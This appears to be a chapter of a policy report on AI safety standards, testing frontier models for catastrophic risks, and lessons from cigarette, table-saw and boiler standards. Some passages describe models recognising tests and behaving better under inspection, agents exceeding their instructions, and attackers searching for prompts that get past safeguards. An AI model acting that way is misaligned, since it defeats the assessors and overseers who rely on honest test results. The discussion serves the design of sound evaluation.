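Critics can point out that a company can follow every step in a process standard and still release a dangerous model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight promising AI standards and rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and level of detail, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. An empty standard may also be worse than none, because a buyer who sees a certificate may assume somebody has checked the model. In Europe, the standstill rule keeps national bodies from filling the gap.

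The criticism is mostly right about recommendations and "shall consider", because a developer can ignore the danger under either wording and still keep its certificate. It is less convincing against a clause that requires a developer to set a limit, test against it and obey it. The developer then has to decide what it considers too dangerous before it knows the test result, although it may still choose a bad limit.

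Process requirements also make somebody responsible for risk. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 give that responsibility to top management, so that the people who set a company's priorities know about the risks, and they separate managing risk from overseeing it. Both also stress that the people doing the work need adequate resources, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most frontier frameworks are vague about resources or don't mention them. An executive can more easily forget an engineer's warning in a meeting than sign a document that estimates the number of deaths, and after an accident a court or regulator could use that document to find out who knew about the danger.

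Records help only if someone with an interest in safety can read them. An auditor checks whether the file meets the standard, and probably won't know much about pathogens. Researchers who know the subject can't compare developers' limits if every company keeps its limit private. The process would be much more useful if the standard required companies to publish their limits and the reasons for them, with dangerous details removed. A sceptic could accept this requirement without agreeing that the risk is large. Companies might resist it more, since a competitor or journalist could ask a company why its limit was the highest in the industry.

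Defenders of process standards argue that a committee can tighten the text later. JTC 21 might do this fairly soon. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that if the committee skips the formal vote on a standard under the exceptional measures of October 2025, it will address public enquiry comments in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publishing the first. This suggests that the committee cannot use the shortcut to add wording that the national bodies never saw, but a good comment on severe harm would also have to wait for the next version.

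Tightening the clause needs a majority, and the sceptics may still be on the committee. Their case would be weaker if several years of records showed that developers could run the tests at a reasonable cost, or that some models had come close to their limits. If the records showed nothing alarming, the sceptics could use them to get the clause removed. Supporters of the clause should accept that possibility, since the evidence might show that the danger was smaller than expected.

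Some compromises are also easier to reverse than others. Once a committee has accepted a standard's subject, it can more easily move a test from an informative annex into the requirements, or add a number where each developer had set its own. Widening the scope of an ISO or IEC project takes a two-thirds vote, and changing the definition of risk would affect every clause that relies on it. A member who must compromise to get a first edition published should therefore probably concede the number and hold out for the scope and the definition.

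## Testing for harms that are rare or have never happened

A clause's supporters may lose less than it seems by conceding the numerical threshold, because nobody yet knows how to derive a good one. Even if every member of a committee feared an AI-assisted epidemic, they would still have to decide which test result makes a model safe enough to release, and they would have no past epidemic of that kind to check their choice against.

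### Why assessors have to reach the same verdict

A requirement can support a certificate only if two competent assessors who examine the same model would give it the same result. Otherwise a developer that fails with one audit firm can try another, and a buyer cannot tell what the certificate means.

Testers commonly look for dangerous behaviour by red teaming, which means attacking a model to see what they can make it do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists factors that can change the outcome, including who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

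These differences could decide whether a model meets the clause that barred any release above a score of 20%. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of success. An assessor who tries every dangerous question once will score the model at about 5%, and it passes. If another assessor tries each question ten times and counts it as a success when any attempt works, the score is about 40% and the same model fails. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements of safety. It cites Anthropic's view that red teaming is a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests.

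A committee could prescribe the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring. It would have to keep the questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass. Assessors would then agree on a model's score, but they still wouldn't know which scores indicate a dangerous model. Car engineers can compare crash-test results with injuries in real accidents, but no model has caused mass death, so assessors can't check test scores against that outcome.

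Smaller incidents are a poor substitute. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted public attention. The agent incidents of summer 2026 at least give people who study loss of control some near misses to examine. A near miss with biological weapons would be harder to spot, because someone who got help from a model and then gave up would probably tell no one.

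### What a clean run of tests can show

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a failure, and no trial affects another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives exact bounds for short runs of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

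A developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. If an automated trial costs €0.10, the total is €300,000, which a frontier developer can afford. But if each trial requires an untrained volunteer to spend weeks in a laboratory with the model's help, at a cost of €5,000, the total is €15 billion.

A target of one failure per million messages may also be too weak. If people send a popular model a billion messages a day, that target allows 1,000 failures a day.

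A safe model can also fail the test. A model with a true failure rate half the permitted one has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. Even a model with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail the test about one time in four. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends setting limits on both kinds of error, passing a bad system and failing a good one, before choosing the number of test cases. A committee that did this would normally need more than three million trials and would have to allow a few failures.

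Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, rates a test by the largest factor by which its result can change someone's belief. For a harm that a dangerous model causes in one trial in 100, a clean run of 1,000 trials is about 23,000 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. For a harm that occurs once in a million trials, the same run gives a factor of only 1.001. A committee member who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous would lower the estimate to 9.99%, and a sceptic who started at 0.01% would stay there, so the test would cost money and leave them almost as far apart as before.

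Kaur checked eight collections of tests and found them large enough to assess frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The problem only partly applies to our clause on biological weapons, which concerns whether a model *can* give an amateur substantial help. A model with that ability would probably show it in a large share of competent trials, so fifty clean trials would be informative. The problem matters much more when we ask how often something happens, such as safeguards failing or an agent exceeding its instructions.

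### When more trials do not help

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the model's real use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators. Tests of language models can be correlated too. Three million prompts that reword the same 1,000 questions may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials, and a run with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

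Attackers create a bigger problem because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 50,000 random prompts has about a 5% chance of finding one. An attacker can search for weeks, then reuse any prompt that works and post it online. If the developer blocks that prompt, the attacker looks for another. The failure rate then depends on how hard people try to get past the safeguards, which no random sample can measure.

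Some models may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in normal use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that more capable systems might undermine the accuracy of assessments, particularly when they act as agents. Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Three million clean trials would include only about 3,000 that provide evidence about normal use, so the bound would be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough. An assessor cannot correct for this without knowing how many tests the model recognised, which the scores don't show.

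A developer may also miss a type of failure that nobody thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop looking. It builds on the Good-Turing estimator of 1953, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 20 types of failure each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session reveals a new type is about 0.2%.

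Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary 95% bound, a developer who checks every evening and stops when the bound happens to be low will be too optimistic more than 5% of the time. When Li and colleagues tried their method on records of real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than simpler uses of Good-Turing.

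A committee could write a clause around this method: "The developer shall continue testing until the probability of a new type of failure is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence." The clause names no hazard, so a sceptic would have less reason to object. But the method lets whoever runs the test define what counts as a new type of failure, and two assessors could disagree. The method also assumes a known pattern of use, and a sample of past requests would include few from people trying to start an epidemic. The clause would also give a deleted database the same weight as instructions for growing a pathogen.

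### How aviation and industry handle rates they cannot test

Aviation has the same statistical problem, with an even stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to the standard's limits for systems in frequent or continuous use.

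| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| Aviation | Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

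Before a system enters service, engineers measure how often its parts fail and calculate how the failures combine, rather than running these tests on the whole system. Suppose an aircraft has three computers, any one of which can fly it, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Showing that one computer fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 hours of testing without a failure.

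This calculation does not cover design faults, because three computers that run the same software have the same bugs. IEC 61508 deals with such faults mainly by specifying techniques for design, review and testing, and it calls for more rigour and greater independence of assessors at the higher levels. DO-178C, the main guideline for aircraft software, also requires more evidence when a failure would be more severe, but it does not assign the software a failure rate.

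So even in aviation, an important part of the case for the one-in-a-billion figure is trust in a process. That trust is reasonable because engineers have used such processes for decades and aircraft rarely crash. An AI committee can copy the process but has no comparable record to justify trusting it. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards for frontier AI are recent and some have never had sustained use in real conditions.

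It is also harder to make parts fail independently in AI. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against biological misuse: the model's own refusals, a filter on its output and account monitoring. If each misses one dangerous request in 100 and they fail independently, one in a million gets through. But a coded request might confuse both the model and the filter. If the filter misses half of the requests that get past the model, one in 20,000 gets through, 50 times as many.

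Aircraft designers also know roughly what speeds, loads and weather to expect, while a general-purpose model can receive almost any request. Calculations of metal fatigue don't have to account for an adversary who looks for the weakest part of the design, but tests of a model may have to.

Aviation also has the advantage of a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, that sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so manufacturers do not have to agree on it among themselves. AI companies largely set their own risk criteria.

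Some researchers and developers want to use safety cases, which other industries already require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could use one to combine test results with evidence about safeguards and attackers' behavior. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Consistency also remains a problem, because two assessors can read the same argument and disagree about whether it succeeds.

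### The open measurement problems

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues sort unsolved problems by cause: experts lack a consensus, frontier AI does not fit established risk management, or companies have not put accepted practice into effect. They also name who should work on each problem. The table lists the problems that matter most for testing for catastrophic risk.

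| Open problem | Main cause | Are standards bodies asked to work on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping capability tests valid and reproducible as models improve | No consensus | No |
| Inferring real-world effects from test results | No consensus | No |
| Modelling risks that have little historical data | No consensus | No |
| Combining tests, usage data, incident reports and other evidence | Poor fit with established methods | No |
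| Giving outside assessors enough access without creating new dangers | No consensus | Yes |
| Tying risk criteria to actual harm | Poor fit with established methods | Yes |
| Judging the total of several different risks | Poor fit with established methods | Yes |
| Applying criteria consistently across developers | Poor implementation | Yes |

A test may miss what a model can do because the testers gave it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. If a model fails to help with a pathogen in March and a user gives it better software in June, the March result may no longer apply. Small changes to a prompt can also alter a test's result.

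Even with a valid capability test, calculating expected deaths requires estimates of how many people would try to cause harm, how many could obtain the materials and how often they would succeed. For events with little history, risk analysts can ask experts for estimates, but Ziosi and colleagues say the limits of this approach for frontier AI need more study. The surveys of AI researchers suggest that such estimates could be far apart.

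Deciding how much access to give assessors is a more practical difficulty. Assessors who see only a model's outputs tend to find fewer risks than those who can examine how it works, but deeper access could help someone steal the model. A committee could make progress by specifying secure test environments and who may use them.

The division of labour in the table seems sensible. A standards committee is poorly placed to discover how to predict an epidemic from a test score, but it can require every developer to use the same baseline, explain its criteria and add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for such a margin, and Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave it out.

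Government institutes are also working on several of these problems, including the need for comparable tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of these institutes, whose members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, completed its first best-practice document at a July meeting in Seoul, where members also discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. The institutes can publish guidance without a ballot of national standards bodies, and a standards committee can later borrow from it.

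### What ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers

SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a document about some of these tests. It covers red teaming and benchmarking of systems that take a text prompt and return text. Red teaming searches for weaknesses, while benchmarking scores a model on a set of tasks against criteria chosen in advance. According to the proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which counts safety as part of "quality", the document will include requirements as well as guidance and will explain how to interpret and record results.

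The proposal says that current methods are fragmented and that industry, including model developers, wants consistent ones. Its examples of risks are false output, toxic language, misinformation, bias and the disclosure of sensitive data. None of these is catastrophic in itself, though a red team could use the same methods to test whether a model would help with biological weapons. The proposal excludes attacks that do not use prompts, such as corrupting a model's training data. Since it covers systems that return text, it may also miss much of what an agent does when running software or breaking into a network.

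The document will set out what an assessment should cover, but the proposal rules out specific quantitative details such as a "minimum number of prompts". This makes the document considerably weaker for rare harms. If the trials were independent, a developer that ran 50 clean trials has shown a failure rate below about 6%, and one that ran three million has shown a rate below one in a million. If the final text follows the proposal, it will set no minimum number of trials to distinguish these two developers. Requiring developers to report the number of trials would at least let readers calculate these limits themselves.

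A standard can reasonably leave numbers out, because the right number of prompts depends on the harm and a fixed minimum might encourage developers to pad a test with near-duplicates. SC 42 has taken this approach before. According to the AI Standards Hub, an earlier ISO/IEC specification on evaluating AI quality omits exact metrics and thresholds because they vary with the system.

EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says that Singapore proposed the project and calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It will be a Technical Specification rather than a full standard. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards body, shows that voting on the proposal had closed by June 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* dates the project's start to 12 September 2025. In June 2026 ISO still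 listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. The project builds on part 7 of the same series, which covers red teaming. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* shows that SC 42 registered part 7 in April 2025.

The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, who also co-leads JTC 21's risk management project, according to the AI Standards Hub's profile *James Gealy*. SaferAI, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, therefore has more influence over testing standards than its size would suggest. Gealy also co-wrote the list of open problems, so at least one person in the working group knows them well.

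MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is contributing to part 8. It says the central question of that part is what makes a benchmark useful. Two other parts of the series already cite its benchmarks as examples. MLCommons has relevant experience, but it also benefits if companies use its tests.

### Could disagreement keep a model off the market?

Koen Holtman, who co-wrote the 2023 guide to the AI Act standards with Pouget, has argued from inside JTC 21 that disagreement among experts need not weaken a safety standard. He reasons that if a standard demands a certain level of safety, and the experts cannot agree on any evidence that would show a system has reached it, the standard will contain no method for showing it and the system will have no way to comply. If the law also requires compliance with the standard, the developer cannot sell the system in the EU or,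 if it is an online service, must keep EU residents from using it.

Holtman adds that the most unpredictable systems are the easiest cases, because experts who disagree about a lot can quickly agree that they have no way to verify such systems.

This would reverse the position of the consultant who opposed our clause on biological weapons. In Holtman's account, the lack of a test is the developer's problem, and the sceptics have a reason to help find a test.

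But the argument works only if the safety requirement stays in the standard while the experts debate the evidence. With catastrophic risk, they usually disagree about the requirement too. The ISO and IEC drafting rules encourage a committee that cannot find a test to weaken or delete the clause, and neither step keeps a model off the market.

Holtman acknowledges that the AI Act also gives companies other options if they cannot comply with the standards, though he denies that these let them escape expert scrutiny. But for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, a company that works directly from the legal text assesses its own system, so the system may get little outside scrutiny before it is sold.

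When the AI Act standards ran late, the EU postponed the legal duties rather than keep high-risk systems off the market. This suggests that lawmakers are reluctant to let a gap in the standards stop sales. It does not refute Holtman, because the standards were late for many reasons besides disagreement over verification.

The available texts also suggest weaker requirements. The draft European risk management standard lets providers choose their own acceptable levels of risk, and the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 avoids numbers. Under either, a developer could proceed when experts disagree about how much evidence is enough.

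IEC 61508 offers some support for Holtman. Its 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three higher safety integrity levels. A company can still use it but has to justify the decision. The standard could build on its experts' shared view that failures in safety equipment kill people.

Holtman's outcome is therefore most likely where the law already demands safety and everyone accepts the hazard, as with AI that controls an insulin pump. For catastrophic risk, a weakened requirement seems much more likely. Supporters could try to write his default into the text with a clause such as "The developer shall not release the model until an independent assessor has confirmed, by a published method, that it does not give substantial help with biological weapons." If no such method existed, the developer could not claim conformity for a model it had released.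 Sceptics would notice this too, and could block the clause in a full international standard with just over a quarter of the votes.

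## Earlier committees whose members doubted the hazard

Sceptics on a committee can shape a standard as well as block clauses. Cigarette makers dominated ISO's tobacco committee and helped to write a test that governments used for decades, although its results were far below what smokers inhale. American saw makers kept a safety device out of their voluntary standard, although nobody disputed that saws cut off fingers. Steam boiler makers, by contrast, had to accept strict rules after a series of deadly explosions.

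### The cigarette test

ISO set up its tobacco committee, TC 126, in 1968. At the time, cigarette makers publicly disputed that smoking causes disease. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* describes how the heads of seven companies founded a joint body in 1977–78 and agreed to maintain that there was a "controversy" over smoking and health.

TC 126 never had to settle that question. Its scope, according to iTeh's *ISO/TC 126*, is mainly terminology and test methods. CORESTA, a research organisation that the industry dominated, did much of the technical work. It developed and compared methods, and TC 126 turned them into standards.

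US legal settlements later forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents. In one from the early 1990s, a Philip Morris employee estimated that TC 126 was about 80% industry, a higher share than anyone has claimed for JTC 21. He advised doing all the technical work in CORESTA and then having ISO endorse it. In 1996, when government laboratories wanted a say in the tests for hand-rolled cigarettes, CORESTA's scientific commission planned to settle the method before inviting them to help validate it.

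The standard machine takes a 35 ml puff once a minute. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. If 80% of each puff is air from these holes, the machine draws only 7 ml of undiluted smoke a minute. A smoker who covers the holes with lips or fingers and takes a 55 ml puff every 30 seconds draws 110 ml a minute, almost 16 times as much, though the cigarette also burns down faster. *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography from a One-Week Natural Environment Study* notes that people who smoked "low yield" brands took larger, longer and more frequent puffs.

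Competition between companies exposed part of the problem. British American Tobacco sold a brand called Barclay as having 1 mg of tar, but it gave about 5 mg when a smoker's lips blocked the air channels in its filter. Philip Morris objected, and the two companies fought over the test at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. British American Tobacco replied that every ventilated cigarette delivers more to a person than to the testing machine. In 1989 they agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's and not change how ordinary ones were measured. Philip Morris gained by exposing its rival, but correcting the wider flaw would have raised both companies' tar figures. AI developers may likewise challenge a competitor's benchmark score more readily than a benchmark that makes all their models look safe.

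### How much blame the committee deserves

Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, defends the test in a journal published by a tobacco research institute. He notes that a US government agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), specified the first machine standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its own. The FTC stated in 1967 that the purpose was to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and according to Baker nobody expected the results to predict what a person would inhale. He adds that public health scientists themselves asked for lower-tar cigarettes, and that smokers who switched to them did take in somewhat less.

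Baker is right that the industry did not invent the test on its own. But the test's narrow purpose does little to help a smoker who sees "light" on the packet, and the companies understood how useful the method was. In a 1993 memo, a Philip Morris executive described preparing for a European limit of 15 mg of tar by harmonising the test methods of different countries. Under the new ISO method, the reading for Marlboro fell from about 15.5 mg to 14.5 mg without any change to the cigarette. Baker calls the differences between the national methods small, about 10% for tar, but an even smaller difference was enough to bring Marlboro under the legal limit.

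The FTC withdrew its guidance in 2008 because the machine-smoking results were poor indicators of exposure (Hensel and Robinson, 2022, *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior*). ISO acknowledged in the method's fifth edition (2012) that no machine regime can represent all human smoking.

Changing the method took much longer than criticising it. According to ISO (2014), TC 126 set up a working group in 2007, after a British proposal, to develop a new smoking regime. The committee published a more intense regime in October 2018 (ISO, 2018), but it also kept the old method. ISO now lists the World Health Organization and an alliance of tobacco-control groups alongside CORESTA as liaisons, which have no vote.

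### A test that the law could not drop

EU law still uses the old method to enforce its limits of 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide per cigarette. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, has repeatedly tested cigarettes with an intense method that blocks the filter holes. In a test of 100 brands, RIVM measured levels at least twice as high as the manufacturers' ISO figures, and for some cigarettes more than 20 times as high. RIVM later tested every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands. Its report *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) states that all the brands exceeded the tar and carbon monoxide limits and only three met the nicotine limit.

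A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking had asked the national regulator in 2018 to make sure that cigarettes met the limits. The dispute went to the EU's highest court twice:

- In February 2022 the court ruled that the ISO method bound manufacturers but not the public generally, because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022).
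- In November 2022 a Rotterdam court ordered the regulator to act. The regulator, the health ministry and several tobacco companies appealed.
- In April 2026 the EU court ruled that the foundation could not rely on another method, since it had in fact had access to the ISO text. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) adds that such access must be free.
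- The Dutch appeal court then followed that ruling and annulled the order, as Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports.

A letter to parliament in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen describes the regulator and the ministry as very critical of the test, but they were bound by the directive. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's website, TabakNee, argues that only a change to EU law can end the practice.

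A weak AI test could become just as hard to remove if a law named it. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by making the test expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works.

But a stricter test is not necessarily more accurate. *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions* (Hammond, Wiebel and colleagues, 2007) examined data on 238 Canadian brands and concluded that none of the alternative regimes, including the intense one, predicted human exposure any better. Hammond and colleagues wanted regulators to take the numbers off packets while researchers worked on better methods. RIVM considers the intense method closer to what smokers inhale, and it may well give a more realistic overall level but still fail to show which brand exposes a given smoker to less. An AI committee could make the same mistake by adding more attacks to a red-teaming test and assuming that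 the score now predicts harm.

### The table saw that stops itself

Table-saw makers could not plausibly deny that their saws were dangerous. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that saw blades sent about 30,000 people a year to emergency departments, several thousand of them with amputations. A remedy, the SawStop system, was invented in 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. SawStop runs a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin contact changes the signal, and a spring then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second.

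The main voluntary standard, UL 987, came to require a better guard and a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that helps keep the saw from throwing wood back at the user. It did not require automatic blade-stopping. Manufacturers objected to its cost and to depending on one company's patents, and argued that guards work if people use them. But many users take the guard off because it gets in the way. CPSC staff found no discernible fall in injuries after the standard changed.

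That finding mattered because US law requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. A weak standard can therefore help an industry avoid regulation, but only while the regulator believes it works.

SawStop's inventors petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory rule in 2003. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the CPSC started work on a rule in October 2011 and proposed one in May 2017. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 mm into a test probe, a stand-in for a finger, that approached the blade at one metre per second. At that speed, the saw has 3.5 thousandths of a second to react after contact. Any competent laboratory could measure the cut, so the saw makers could not object that nobody had a test, as our consultant did to the clause on biological weapons.

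The CPSC estimated that the rule's benefits to society would exceed its costs by hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It issued a revised proposal in November 2023, and Woodworking Network reports that people in the trade had expected the rule to take effect soon. But in August 2025 the CPSC's new leadership announced that it would drop the proposal, and the agency formally withdrew it on 29 September.

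In CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, listed unnecessary costs and reduced competition among his reasons for dropping rules. The CPSC later claimed to have prevented a table-saw monopoly. The objection was serious because SawStop had used its patents to keep a rival saw from Bosch off the US market. But the proposed table-saw rule set a performance level without naming a technology, and SawStop had promised in 2024 to give up one important patent if the rule took effect. An AI committee could face a similar dispute if only one company's safeguard met a requirement, so it should settle the licensing terms before it votes.

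Politics also played a part. A court had briefly reinstated CPSC commissioners whom President Trump had removed, until the Supreme Court put that order on hold, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reports that consumer advocates warned the withdrawals would lead to more amputations. Over fourteen years of rulemaking, the manufacturers had little reason to change their standard, because they could wait for a commission that no longer wanted the rule.

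### The boiler code

Steam boilers had been exploding for most of the nineteenth century. In 1865, boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,000 people died. The following year, engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Owners and makers often blamed explosions on careless operators, much as saw makers later blamed injuries on people who removed the guards from their saws.

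On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. After another explosion at a shoe factory in nearby Lynn, the state created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907. The chief boiler inspector chaired it, and the other members were a boiler user, a manufacturer, an insurer and an operating engineer. The members had opposed interests, but the state would enforce their rules, so manufacturers could not have avoided regulation by refusing to agree.

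Other states began writing their own rules, and a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. This gave manufacturers a reason to want a common code, even a strict one. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee that included boiler and steel makers, an insurer and professors, and its first code appeared in 1915.

The code gave a formula for the highest pressure at which a new boiler could run:

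*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

*S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the shell, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, *R* the inside radius and *F* a safety factor of 5. If a shell is half an inch thick with an inside radius of 30 inches, its steel breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and its joint is 85% as strong as the plate, it should burst at about 779 pounds per square inch. The owner may run it at no more than a fifth of that, 156, and any two inspectors with the same measurements will get the same limit.

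The safety factor of 5 was a margin for bad steel, hidden cracks and whatever else the engineers did not understand. The committee could not derive it from a known probability of explosion. ASME later lowered the factor as materials and inspection improved. A cautious margin was easier to accept because it could be relaxed with evidence, and an AI committee could offer sceptics the same terms. But it would first need a measured limit to apply the margin to. Engineers could find a boiler's limit by raising the pressure until it burst, but nobody knows what test score would show that an AI model could help cause an epidemic.

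Boiler explosions became much rarer in the following decades, although pressures rose. Better steel, welding and inspection contributed to the decline along with the code.

### What made the difference

Three cases can't establish a general rule, especially since the boiler code is here because it succeeded. They do suggest which conditions matter.

| Condition | Cigarettes | Table saws | Boilers |
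|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the harm | Disease decades later | Immediate, usually one person at a time | Immediate, sometimes dozens of deaths |
| A sound test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful members who wanted strict rules | Few | Few | Insurers and state inspectors |
| Pressure from the law | Limits that relied on the flawed test | A proposed rule, later withdrawn | State rules already in force |
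| Result | A misleading test that is still in use | No requirement for blade-stopping | A strict code with numbers |

The saw case shows that visible injuries and a good test are not enough when the companies that would bear the cost can delay. Boiler makers could not delay because Massachusetts had already regulated boilers. Legal pressure could also work on AI companies if they believe the law will last. The EU weakened that belief when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, though it may have had good reasons. Conflicting laws in different places could help by making a single strict standard attractive to developers that operate in all of them.

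Insurers are less certain to support AI safety standards. With boilers, they could estimate losses from many explosions, and each loss was small enough to pay for. Suppose an insurer covers an AI developer for up to €1 billion. An accident that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 10 million would probably both use up the whole policy, so the insurer has no financial reason to care about the difference. It does have a reason to demand measures such as isolating models during tests to prevent smaller disasters, and some of these measures would also reduce the risk of large ones.

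Cigarettes may be the closest parallel for AI testing, because their makers could design the product around the test. An AI model, unlike a boiler, might behave better when it is being inspected. So whoever runs an AI test needs to be independent of the developers and free to change the questions. Government laboratories did not meet these conditions in the early work on cigarettes.

The accident itself is the hardest condition to reproduce. The Brockton boiler explosion killed 58 people, but society could survive the loss, and engineers could examine the wreck and make the next boiler safer. Waiting for an equivalent AI catastrophe would mean accepting the harm that the standard is supposed to prevent, and after an extinction nobody would be left to write one. Disasters also don't bring quick reform on their own. The Massachusetts board came 42 years after the *Sultana* disaster.

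Smaller incidents, such as the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, are the best available substitute. But that attack provides almost no evidence about whether a model can help an amateur grow a pathogen. For that hazard, supporters of a requirement may have to develop the test and have a draft ready before any accident, so that a committee alarmed by a near miss does not have to adopt whatever method the industry already uses.

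## Why EU law left the largest models to a code of practice

The EU can give a JTC 21 standard legal backing, much as Massachusetts did for its boiler rules, but only on subjects the European Commission has requested. The Commission has requested no standards on the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers can instead follow a Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for the Commission in less than ten months, and it includes biological weapons and loss of control among the risks a developer has to assess.

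### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985 the EU has usually put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and left the technical detail to standards. A requirement becomes a usable standard in these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Parliament and Council | State a goal in general terms, such as managing a system's risks |
| Standardisation request | Commission | Asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for standards and sets conditions, though they may refuse |
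| Draft | The standards body | Experts write the text and national bodies vote |
| Assessment | Commission | Compares the text with the law and the request |
| Citation | Commission | Publishes a reference in the Official Journal |
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities and courts | Treat a company that follows the standard as compliant unless someone shows otherwise |
| Formal objection | Parliament or a member state | Asks the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation |

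The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, so a regulator who suspects that a company manages risk badly has to prove it.

The Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction* made the Commission's own responsibility clearer. A builder had sued its supplier of crushed rock after cracks appeared in a Dublin youth centre, and the dispute depended on a harmonised standard for the rock. The court noted that the Commission subjects the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and checks the final draft before citing it.

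In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission accepted both responsibilities but said it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies with the law. We can therefore blame the Commission if it cites a standard that falls short of the AI Act, but not if JTC 21 ignores a hazard outside the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

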